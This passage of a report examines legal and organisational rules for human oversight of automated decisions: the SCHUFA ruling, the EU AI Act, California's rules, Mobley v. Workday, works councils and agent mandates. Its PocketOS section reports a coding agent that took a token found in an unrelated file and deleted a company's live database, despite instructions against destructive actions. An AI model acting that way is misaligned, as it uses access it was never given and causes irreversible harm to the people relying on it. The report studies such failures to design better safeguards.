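| EU Platform Work Directive | Human review for platform workers, and consultation of their representatives | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| German Works Constitution Act | Agreement with the works council on technology that can monitor staff | In force |

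### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR protects individuals, so the baker could rely on it if she borrowed in her own name, but probably not if her company did.

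A decision can still count as "solely" automated when a person signs off on it. European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, a bank could not turn its refusals into human decisions just by having someone click "approve" on each one. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

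The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then faced a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which one company calculated the score and another made the decision. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

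The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether an agency already makes an automated decision by calculating a score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To establish the effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.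 Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this finding of fact turned the score into a decision.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have asked SCHUFA for this information, and the bank could not have supplied it because lenders generally don't have it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that a company cannot refuse such a request just by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

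This is close to a legal test of real authority. Bank staff had the formal right to lend to OQ, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the ruling applies even if humans took part, because staff followed the score in almost all credit decisions. The judges attached legal duties to whoever had effective control over the result. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

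It is less clear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. At the branch, officers refused all 700 applications that scored below 540, and 240 of the 300 that scored between 540 and the cut-off of 600. Overall they refused 94% of the applications below the cut-off, which seems to fit "almost all". But they refused only 80% of the upper group, where they clearly used some judgment. A score of 530 might therefore count as a decision while the baker's 540 did not, although the same software produced both. The branch's score also comes from the bank itself, so the gap between two companies would not arise, and a court might look only at how the bank reached its refusal.

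A high refusal rate is imperfect evidence that the score controls the decision. The Wiesbaden court went further than counting refusals and found that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract. A bank that wanted to dispute such a finding could have officers assess a sample of files without the score. If they refused the same applicants, the bank would have a good argument that the score was only evidence the officers weighed.

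Under the ruling, the legal status of a SCHUFA score depends on how other companies use it. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and as information at another. Co-production researchers would expect this, but an agency that sells scores to thousands of customers can hardly check how each one uses them. The cautious course is to treat every score as a decision and meet the legal requirements that follow.

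### Who must be able to stop a high-risk system

The EU AI Act does not depend on proving, after the event, who controlled a decision. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including assessing an individual's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

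| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | She knows that the score is unreliable after an interrupted year of trading |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Her training includes cases in which the score was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 540 implies about the chance of default |
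| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve the baker's loan |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the refusal letters if a data feed fails |

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. A bank that builds its own scoring system has both sets of duties.

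Both companies could do all this and still leave the officer with little real authority. The provider might supply an override button and the bank might train her to use it, but give her only four minutes for each file and require her to justify every override in writing. She could argue that four minutes is not the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time. It also does not stop a bank from making an override more work than a refusal. Awareness of over-reliance may not help much either, since reviewers in experiments missed many wrong outputs.

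For one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. The requirement resembles the double reading of breast scans in Denmark and makes one person's inattention less likely to decide the outcome.

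Companies can't avoid the rules by calling a system advisory. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. But the exemption does not cover any system that profiles individuals, as credit scoring does. The drafters apparently recognised that a score can matter a lot even when someone else makes the decision.

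These oversight duties do not bind the bank yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. If the bank refused the baker in December 2026, Article 22 would apply to the decision but Article 14 would not.

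### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator narrowed its definition of automated decision-making after widespread criticism. The early draft described in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* included technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, for example by producing a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor, which is almost exactly what happened in the SCHUFA case. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

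The rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A signature alone therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does review by an officer who understands the score and can overrule it but never opens the rest of the file.

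California's rule-makers look at what the reviewer does, while the CJEU looked at what happens to the applicants, so the two tests can give different answers for the same bank. Suppose one officer studies every file closely and agrees with an accurate score 98% of the time. She passes California's test, but her record looks like the one that led the CJEU to treat SCHUFA's score as a decision. A second officer glances at each file and approves a third of the low scorers on a hunch. A low score does not lead to refusal in almost all of his cases, but he has not done the analysis that California requires. An investigator would need both the record of outcomes and some evidence of how the officers worked to tell them apart.

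If the technology falls within the rules, consumers can opt out of it in certain contexts and can get details of how the business used it in a significant decision. A business can avoid these duties by providing sufficient human involvement, according to National Law Review. This gives it a reason to add a reviewer, but not necessarily to find out whether the reviewer improves anything. The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed a provision on evaluating the need for human involvement from its requirements for risk assessments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

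### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In the SCHUFA case, the agency said its customers made the decisions. Workday, an American company that supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations, has made the same argument in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he claimed that Workday's screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He said employers had turned him down at the screening stage for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

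His case was difficult because Workday had never been his prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Such claims allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

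Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that, under this theory, an agent can be liable as an employer if employers have delegated to it functions they traditionally carry out themselves, such as rejecting candidates. Workday replied that its tool merely applied the employers' own criteria. In a passage quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software did more than this and was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She decided only whether his allegations would be enough if proven, not whether they were true.

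The most important recent ruling on liability came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that, under California law, its liability as an agent must depend on that of its customers. She held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities that it carries out on an employer's behalf. In early July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she also refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants.

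The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim. The central question was whether Workday's system disadvantaged older applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that common evidence could answer this, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up this group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings, which Lin will consider at a hearing on 9 March 2027.

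Workday opposes the group claims on the grounds that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that a court could therefore judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Co-production researchers would recognise the idea behind this argument, and the same software may well have more authority at one employer than at another. But if this always prevented a group claim, a vendor would become harder to sue as its customers became more varied, even if its model had the same flaw everywhere.

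Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would show how often older and younger applicants failed with and without the features. The plaintiffs' evidence does not show this either, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include applicants' ages and their expert did not analyse the effect of age.

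When several firms share a decision, each may see too little of it to notice a problem. An employer that rejects Mobley once has no reason to suspect discrimination. Any pattern would appear only across many employers' rejections. The vendor is best placed to look for one, but it would have little legal reason to do so if only the employers were liable. Even if the vendor is liable, outsiders may not learn the results. According to Law360, a judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege.

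Under the June ruling, a bank or employer that buys such a system remains liable for its own conduct, even if the vendor is also liable for its part. A contract can settle who reimburses whom, but it can't remove an applicant's right to sue.

### Laws that make employers negotiate

The rules described so far all depend on who made a decision or who could have stopped it. Some labour laws also regulate how employers introduce a system, and give the workers who will be subject to it a part in that process.

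The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask the platform to explain a decision that an automated system took or supported, and to review it. The platform must reply to a review request in writing within two weeks. Because the directive includes decisions that a system only supported, a platform can't escape review by having someone click to approve the system's recommendation. This also avoids the dispute over what "solely" means in Article 22 of the GDPR.

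The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence and authority to override them. It protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, which neither Article 14 nor California's test does. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. They must also inform and consult the representatives before introducing such a system or substantially changing it. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law, so a courier's rights still depend on what each country has enacted.

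Consultation leaves the final say with the platform. In Germany, however, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before it introduces or uses technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that the technology only has to be capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to an expert without having to prove it needs one.

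At a German bank, this would cover much of what determines the officer's real authority. Because the scoring system records which officer overrode which recommendation, the bank could use it to monitor performance, so the works council would have to agree to its use. The council could insist that managers not use the override record in appraisals, or that officers give as much justification for accepting a recommended refusal as for overriding one. The officers' representatives could therefore negotiate over the override form before it was introduced, whereas officers at the bank in the example had to adapt to it afterwards.

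These laws come closest to governing negotiation itself. They specify who must take part in the discussion, when it must happen and, in Germany, what follows if it fails, but they leave open whether the officer or the score should prevail. This suits the co-production model and addresses one of its weaknesses, which is that "negotiation" can describe an arrangement in which one side had no power to refuse.

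The German right applies only where employees have elected a works council, and most small firms have none. It also protects employees from surveillance rather than giving them a general say over AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used it through their own accounts and the employer could not see the data. The result might have been different if the employer had been able to see it, although ChatGPT's influence on their work would have been the same.

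A works council also does not represent the baker. It might defend the officers' freedom to override the score even if they used that freedom badly, and it has no right under section 87 to set the bank's lending policy. A strict cut-off could serve her better than a well-negotiated compromise between the officers and their managers. Co-determination at work therefore can't replace the rights that Article 22 gives to the person affected.

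### Whether a required human protects anyone

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies rely on. The requirement then legitimises a faulty or controversial system, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge. It also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

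Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of this democratic review, but a regulator could ask it for the same evidence. Neither Article 14 nor California's test requires a bank to show that its reviewers improve decisions, so Green's criticism seems right on this point. A bank could test its reviewers voluntarily, but banks with the weakest oversight have the least reason to do so.

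Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system, in this case the reviewer, can absorb the blame and so protect the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

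A law that requires a named overseer could make this worse, because investigators would know whom to look for. The overseer in Article 26 has "authority", so a bank could plausibly say she should have used it. The Platform Work Directive protects an overseer who overrides the system, but it is less help to one who failed to. The SCHUFA and Workday rulings are more useful against this danger, because they put legal pressure on the companies that build the systems.

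The best reply to Green and Elish is that there is another reason to have a human besides catching errors in routine files. A named person with the power to refuse gives anyone who objects someone to appeal to. An appeal is easier to review well than a routine file because the applicant says what is wrong and often brings new information. The baker, for example, can explain the roadworks and show the takings from before the street closed. Such information answers Bainbridge's objection that a reviewer can't usefully check a computer with the same data it has already used.

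Appeals also let a bank concentrate its reviewers' time on the refusals that applicants contest. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewing each refusal for four minutes takes 4,000 minutes. If 60 applicants appeal, the same total time allows over an hour for each appeal. But if only 25 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal, the other 25 get no review, and they may well be those with the least confidence or time. Appeals are therefore a good remedy for individuals, but they are a poor way to find out whether the system is biased.

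The reply works only if the person who hears the appeal can actually reverse the decision and does not take the blame for the original score. It also exposes a flaw in how some of these laws treat human involvement. Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome only when a decision was solely automated. If a court accepts an officer's hurried review as real involvement, the baker loses that guarantee. California's opt-out and access rights also stop applying when a reviewer meets the state's test for human involvement. The directive gives more protection to a courier whose account a platform has suspended, because the courier has a right to a review even if a human took part in the original decision.

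## Rules inside organisations for shared decisions

The law leaves many practical questions to the organisation, such as how many minutes a bank officer needs for a file, who should read her reasons for overriding the score, and what should change when officers give the same reason for 50 overrides. The bank needs internal rules to settle these questions, and the three accounts of decision authority support different rules.

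| | AI-assistance | Human-in-the-loop | Co-production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Train users, tell them the system's limits and disclose where AI contributed | Set approval points, and log approvals and overrides | The people affected keep reviewing goals, criteria, roles and work practices |
| At the bank | Officers learn what a score of 540 means, and the file shows that AI drafted the memo | No refusal goes out until an officer approves it, and she gives a reason for any override | Officers, analysts, risk managers and someone who speaks for borrowers revisit the cut-off and the override form |
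| When the effort falls | Mostly at the start | In every case | At regular meetings, and whenever the system changes |
| Likely failure | A trained officer has no time to use her training | Officers approve out of habit | The meetings change nothing, or the strongest department always wins |

A bank can use all three sets of rules at once. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) compares similar arrangements for AI that predicts machine faults. If a technician uses the AI as a personal tool, the company needs little beyond initial training, but the technician may struggle to understand a complex system alone. If a supervisor approves each step of an automated repair process, the work can become monotonous and the supervisor may trust the system too much. If operators and their colleagues adjust the AI themselves, they can use their detailed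 knowledge of the machines, but managers may lose track of who decided what.

### Keeping the organization in the loop

Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and technology at the University of Bochum, developed the idea of "keeping the organization in the loop" with the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer. They argue that a reviewer can control an AI system only if the organisation provides time, training, permission and a way to get the system changed. Herrmann describes eight practices that make this possible.

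| Practice | What it could mean in a factory |
|---|---|
| Coordinating flexible use | Managers state who may reject or adjust a warning, and allow time to check it |
| Preparing staff | Team leaders train operators and encourage them to challenge the system |
| Exchanging experience | Operators record the system's shortcomings and discuss them with colleagues and supervisors |
| Informing others | A service team can find out why an operator overrode an alarm |
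| Watching for outside changes | Managers revise the rules when a contract, a law or the technology changes |
| Supervising quality | Someone tests the system and checks whether overrides were reasonable |
| Linking use and development | Staff try out an adjustment before they make it permanent |
| Fitting the AI to the task | Operators form their own view before they see the system's proposal |

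The idea came from research on predictive maintenance, where software uses sensor data to warn of faults before a machine breaks down. One case was a German car maker's chassis division, which had about 1,500 staff. When the software issued a warning, a plant operator had to inspect the machine, decide whether the warning was right and arrange any repair. Many warnings were false during testing, so operators often collected them and decided which were urgent.

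An operator's override can reach the people who maintain such a system in several steps. The operator records the inspection and explains why the warning was wrong. A team of operators, foremen and specialists then discusses the case, compares it with earlier ones and may try a different threshold for a while. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, adds that managers should notice when staff keep making the same kind of intervention and consider having the technical project team reconfigure the system. Staff then need to hear what has changed, because it affects how they can oversee the system.

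The team has to discuss missed faults as well as overrides. Suppose the software issues 40 warnings in a month, 30 of them false, and each false warning wastes half an hour. A higher threshold would remove 20 of the false warnings and save ten hours, but it would also remove two of the ten correct ones. Operators wouldn't log an override for those two faults because they wouldn't see a warning. If one of the faults stopped the assembly line for a day, the factory would have been better off with the lower threshold. Operators therefore also need to report breakdowns that came without a warning.

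Managers at the car maker considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, partly because they feared that employees would change thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work. Operators worried that key users would know too little about particular machines. The first version of the idea also drew on a commercial-vehicle factory with about 15,000 employees, where a decision to control all the robots from headquarters led to many technical problems.

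In a later case, data analysts and service technicians at a pump manufacturer worked out together why an AI system had flagged unusual readings from customers' pumps. When they understood the cause, they added a rule to a simpler monitoring program, which could show staff which rule had set off an alarm. The technicians learned about data analysis and the analysts learned about pumps. Weekly meetings helped them improve the system.

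The pump manufacturer's case shows that staff can turn what they learn from an AI system into lasting changes. But nobody compared its breakdowns with those of a similar company that worked differently. The evidence from the car maker consists of four interviews and company documents, and some of the arrangements Herrmann describes were only options staff had discussed. In the 2025 paper, Herrmann also warns employers not to assume that people want to exercise oversight.

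### Limits on an agent's authority

Several 2026 proposals focus on which actions an AI agent is allowed to take, because an agent may act before anyone sees what it proposes. A plant operator, by contrast, can reject a warning before anything happens to the machine.

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, recommends a "delegation contract" for each workflow in which an agent can act. This internal record, which is not a legal agreement, states the agent's purpose, which systems it can access, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, its level of autonomy and which events require managers to renew its permission. Those events include a new model, a policy change, an incident and a shift in how often staff override the agent.

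In his example, an agent handles customers' questions about bills. In the lowest of three tiers, it drafts a reply and a person sends it. In the middle tier, it can send a standard message about an invoice if the records match and no stop condition applies. In the highest tier, it can close a narrow class of routine cases without approval while people monitor the results. It can never waive a fee without human approval, even though this may be done on the same screen as sending a message.

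Holmström keeps these permissions separate because an AI can do well at one step and badly at the next. He cites a field experiment in which GPT-4 improved consultants' work on some tasks but made their answers less accurate on another. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its specific failures matter less than the advice to test each step.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a Human-AI Integration Framework for teams, in which every AI output has a named human owner. The team rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that kind of task. These ratings determine which of four tiers of autonomy the AI gets, or whether the team keeps the task for people.

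In Bara's framework, an AI must complete at least three work cycles in the first tier, five in the second and eight in the third before it can move up. It loses autonomy immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. With two-week cycles, an AI would need at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. Developers often release new models sooner than that, so an AI might never reach the top tier if each new model requires a fresh review, as Holmström recommends. Bara acknowledges that his thresholds are estimates that need testing.

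Naming an owner for an AI agent can also be difficult. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, calculates an employee's entitlement, suggests a plan and starts the request. James Cook of IBM told Aquino that it must be clear whether human resources, IT, compliance or the owner of the process is responsible if something goes wrong. A single owner might have no power over another department's part of the work. The company could name an owner for each action and one person who can stop the agent altogether.

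### Hidden checking work and loss of skill

An agent can stay within its mandate and still leave a team worse off. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, therefore recommend judging the whole workflow. In their framework, AI augments work only if it meets six conditions:

- It adds lasting value after the company has counted all the human work.
- People keep meaningful control.
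- Responsibility and recovery procedures are clear.
- Workers continue to learn.
- People can still enter the occupation and advance in it.
- The work retains a purpose.

A company can assess the first three conditions when it introduces the AI and at regular reviews. Assessing the other three requires evidence collected over a longer period.

The first condition covers work that productivity figures often miss, such as checking outputs, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes. In Singapore, 28.5% of firms said they had adopted AI, and 70.7% of these reported higher productivity. Wu and colleagues point out that these figures leave out some of the costs of this work and so can't establish how much the firms gained.

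Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators also applies to delegating work to AI agents, because the tasks that are easiest to delegate are often the ones that teach junior staff to recognise a bad result. To address this, Bara's framework would have people regularly do some of the work without AI, while Wu and colleagues' framework would give reviewers enough substantial work and enough experience of AI failures to keep their skills current.

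Wu and colleagues recommend delegating more to AI where people can easily check the result, reverse an error and tolerate the consequences. They would keep authority with people where a task involves setting goals or interpreting ambiguous evidence. Refunding a customer's card may meet the conditions for delegation, but setting the refund policy probably doesn't.

But a manager might write that policy with an AI's help. Bara admits that his framework cannot yet model continuous co-production, in which a person and an AI develop something through a long conversation. After 40 exchanges about a strategy, for example, there is no single AI output to check. As interim measures, he suggests that people stop every 25 to 30 minutes to explain their decisions without the AI's help, note where the AI suggested a change of direction, and find the three strongest arguments against their conclusion before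 they finish.

Bara is writing about one person's work with an AI, whereas the co-production model also includes negotiation among colleagues. He says his framework does not model organisational politics, so it would have given Weave's developers an owner for their staffing tool but no way to settle what finance and the store managers each wanted from it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

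The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it found a mismatch in login credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed data to be deleted. With a single command, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

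The backups on the same volume also disappeared, and the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes his message of 27 April saying that Railway had recovered it. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The loss was therefore temporary, but the rental firms still had to get through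 a weekend without their recent records.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's customers could limit what a token allowed. Crane wrote that they could not. Abdelwahab says that they could restrict a token to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably have protected the live database, whatever the agent tried to do.

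After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation after the event. More importantly, the agent already had instructions against unrequested destructive actions, according to Crane. A written mandate would have repeated those instructions. To prevent the deletion, PocketOS or Railway needed a limit that the agent could not ignore.

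Disclosure is the rule in the AI-assistance model that would have helped most. Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. General training might have made little difference, since Aquino describes Crane as an experienced developer. A strict rule that the agent may suggest commands but only people may run them would have kept the decision with a person, but it would also have made the agent much less useful.

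Under the human-in-the-loop model, Railway could have required a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, which is one of Crane's demands. This might have worked, although most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when shown one. An override log would have been empty because the software did not prompt anyone for approval. Railway instead delayed permanent deletion by 48 hours for commands sent through its programming interface, as it already did on its dashboard. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, so it does not depend on their attention when they approve a command.

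In a review of the kind that the co-production model recommends, PocketOS's developers and some of the rental firms that depended on them could have listed every token, checked what each one could delete and tried to restore a backup. The rental firms might have asked for a daily copy of their bookings. This is easy to say in hindsight, and a small company may not find the time, but trying to restore the data would have revealed the three-month gap before anyone needed the backup.

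### A mandate for a refund agent

Suppose an online clothes shop wants an agent to issue refunds. Its mandate could look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ilse Maas, the customer service manager, answers for the mandate and the agent's results |
| Permitted actions | Refund damaged goods, or goods that customers return within 30 days; refuse later returns |
| Spending limit | €80 per refund, €150 per customer in 90 days and €5,000 a day in total |
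| Evidence | A matching order and payment, with a photo of the damage or a warehouse record of the return |
| When to pass a case to staff | The records conflict, the refund exceeds a customer limit, or the customer mentions fraud, injury or hardship or asks for a person |
| When to stop completely | The agent reaches the daily limit or loses access to order records, or staff find errors in more than 2% of sampled payments |
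| Withdrawal | Any member of the team can suspend the agent; the payment system then rejects its token and staff take over; only Maas can restart it |
| Expiry | Permission ends after three months, or when the model or refund policy changes, unless Maas renews it |

As the PocketOS case shows, the shop should build the limits into its payment system as well as into the agent's instructions. If a fault made the agent pay €80 a thousand times in one day, the shop would lose €80,000 without the daily limit but at most €5,000 with it.

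In the first quarter, the agent receives 12,000 requests. It pays 9,000, refuses 2,000 and passes 1,000 to staff, who approve 970. Maas then holds a review with two customer service workers, the engineer who maintains the agent, someone from finance, someone from the warehouse and a consumer adviser who has read the complaints. A manager who looked only at the staff approvals might have concluded that the agent was too cautious and raised its spending limit.

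They first work out how much time the agent saved. Staff used to spend six minutes on each request, so 12,000 requests would have taken 1,200 hours. The 1,000 cases that the agent passed on took 250 hours, which suggests a saving of 950 hours. But staff also did other work because of the agent:

| Work | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding cases the agent passed on | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
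| Checking a sample of payments | 1,800 | 3 | 90 |
| Answering customers who wrote again | 1,200 | 10 | 200 |
| Correcting mistakes | 400 | 24 | 160 |
| Total | | | 700 |

The real saving is therefore 500 hours. The group then looks at the refusals, which nobody had to approve. Staff recheck 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that 30 were wrong. This suggests about 300 wrong refusals in the quarter. Many of these customers had returned their goods on time, but the warehouse had taken a week to scan the parcels. The group decides that the agent may still pay refunds but may no longer refuse them. If staff spend six minutes on each of the 2,000 requests it would have refused, the saving falls to 300 hours a quarter. Maas thinks it is worth giving up the other 200 hours to avoid cheating customers.

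The workers also report that three new colleagues have never handled an ordinary refund, because the agent handles them all. Maas gives each new colleague 20 routine requests a week to decide without AI. The warehouse representative points out that one refund in five is for the same jacket, which has the wrong size on its label. Staff could have correctly approved each of these refunds with a button without learning that the shop should fix the label.

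### Which proposals organisations have tried

Some of these rules come from working organisations, while others exist only as proposals.

| Proposal | Use so far | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding experience back into the system | Herrmann describes it at a car maker and a pump manufacturer | Whether it reduces breakdowns |
| Delaying permanent deletion | Railway extended its existing 48-hour delay after the PocketOS incident | How much data it saves |
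| Delegation contract | Holmström illustrates it with billing support | Whether managers keep the contracts up to date |
| Human-AI Integration Framework | Bara applies it to an imaginary software team | Whether its tiers reduce errors |
| Workflow record | Wu and colleagues propose it for pilots and labour-market research | Whether it reveals the full cost of checking |

The pricing analysts at the airline BlueSky also had something close to a working mandate for their system. The case shows that a company can withdraw permission from a system it relies on, but it does not show how well the airline's rules worked compared with others.

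A company with 20 customer service teams could test quarterly reviews by introducing them in ten randomly chosen teams. After a year, it could compare the two groups' wrong refusals and total working hours. It could also plant errors in the agent's output, as Bara suggests for experienced teams, and see how many each group's reviewers caught.

### Objections to governing by negotiation

Continual negotiation is too slow to prevent a failure like that at PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. But people can agree on limits in advance, have software enforce them immediately and let any team member suspend an agent without discussion. They then need to negotiate only about changes to the rules. If the shop's seven reviewers meet for three hours each quarter, they use 21 of the 300 hours that the agent saves. Such meetings would be a waste of time for a tool that corrects spelling.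 Herrmann also sees no single best arrangement, and thinks the effort is more worthwhile in companies that seek continuous improvement and innovation.

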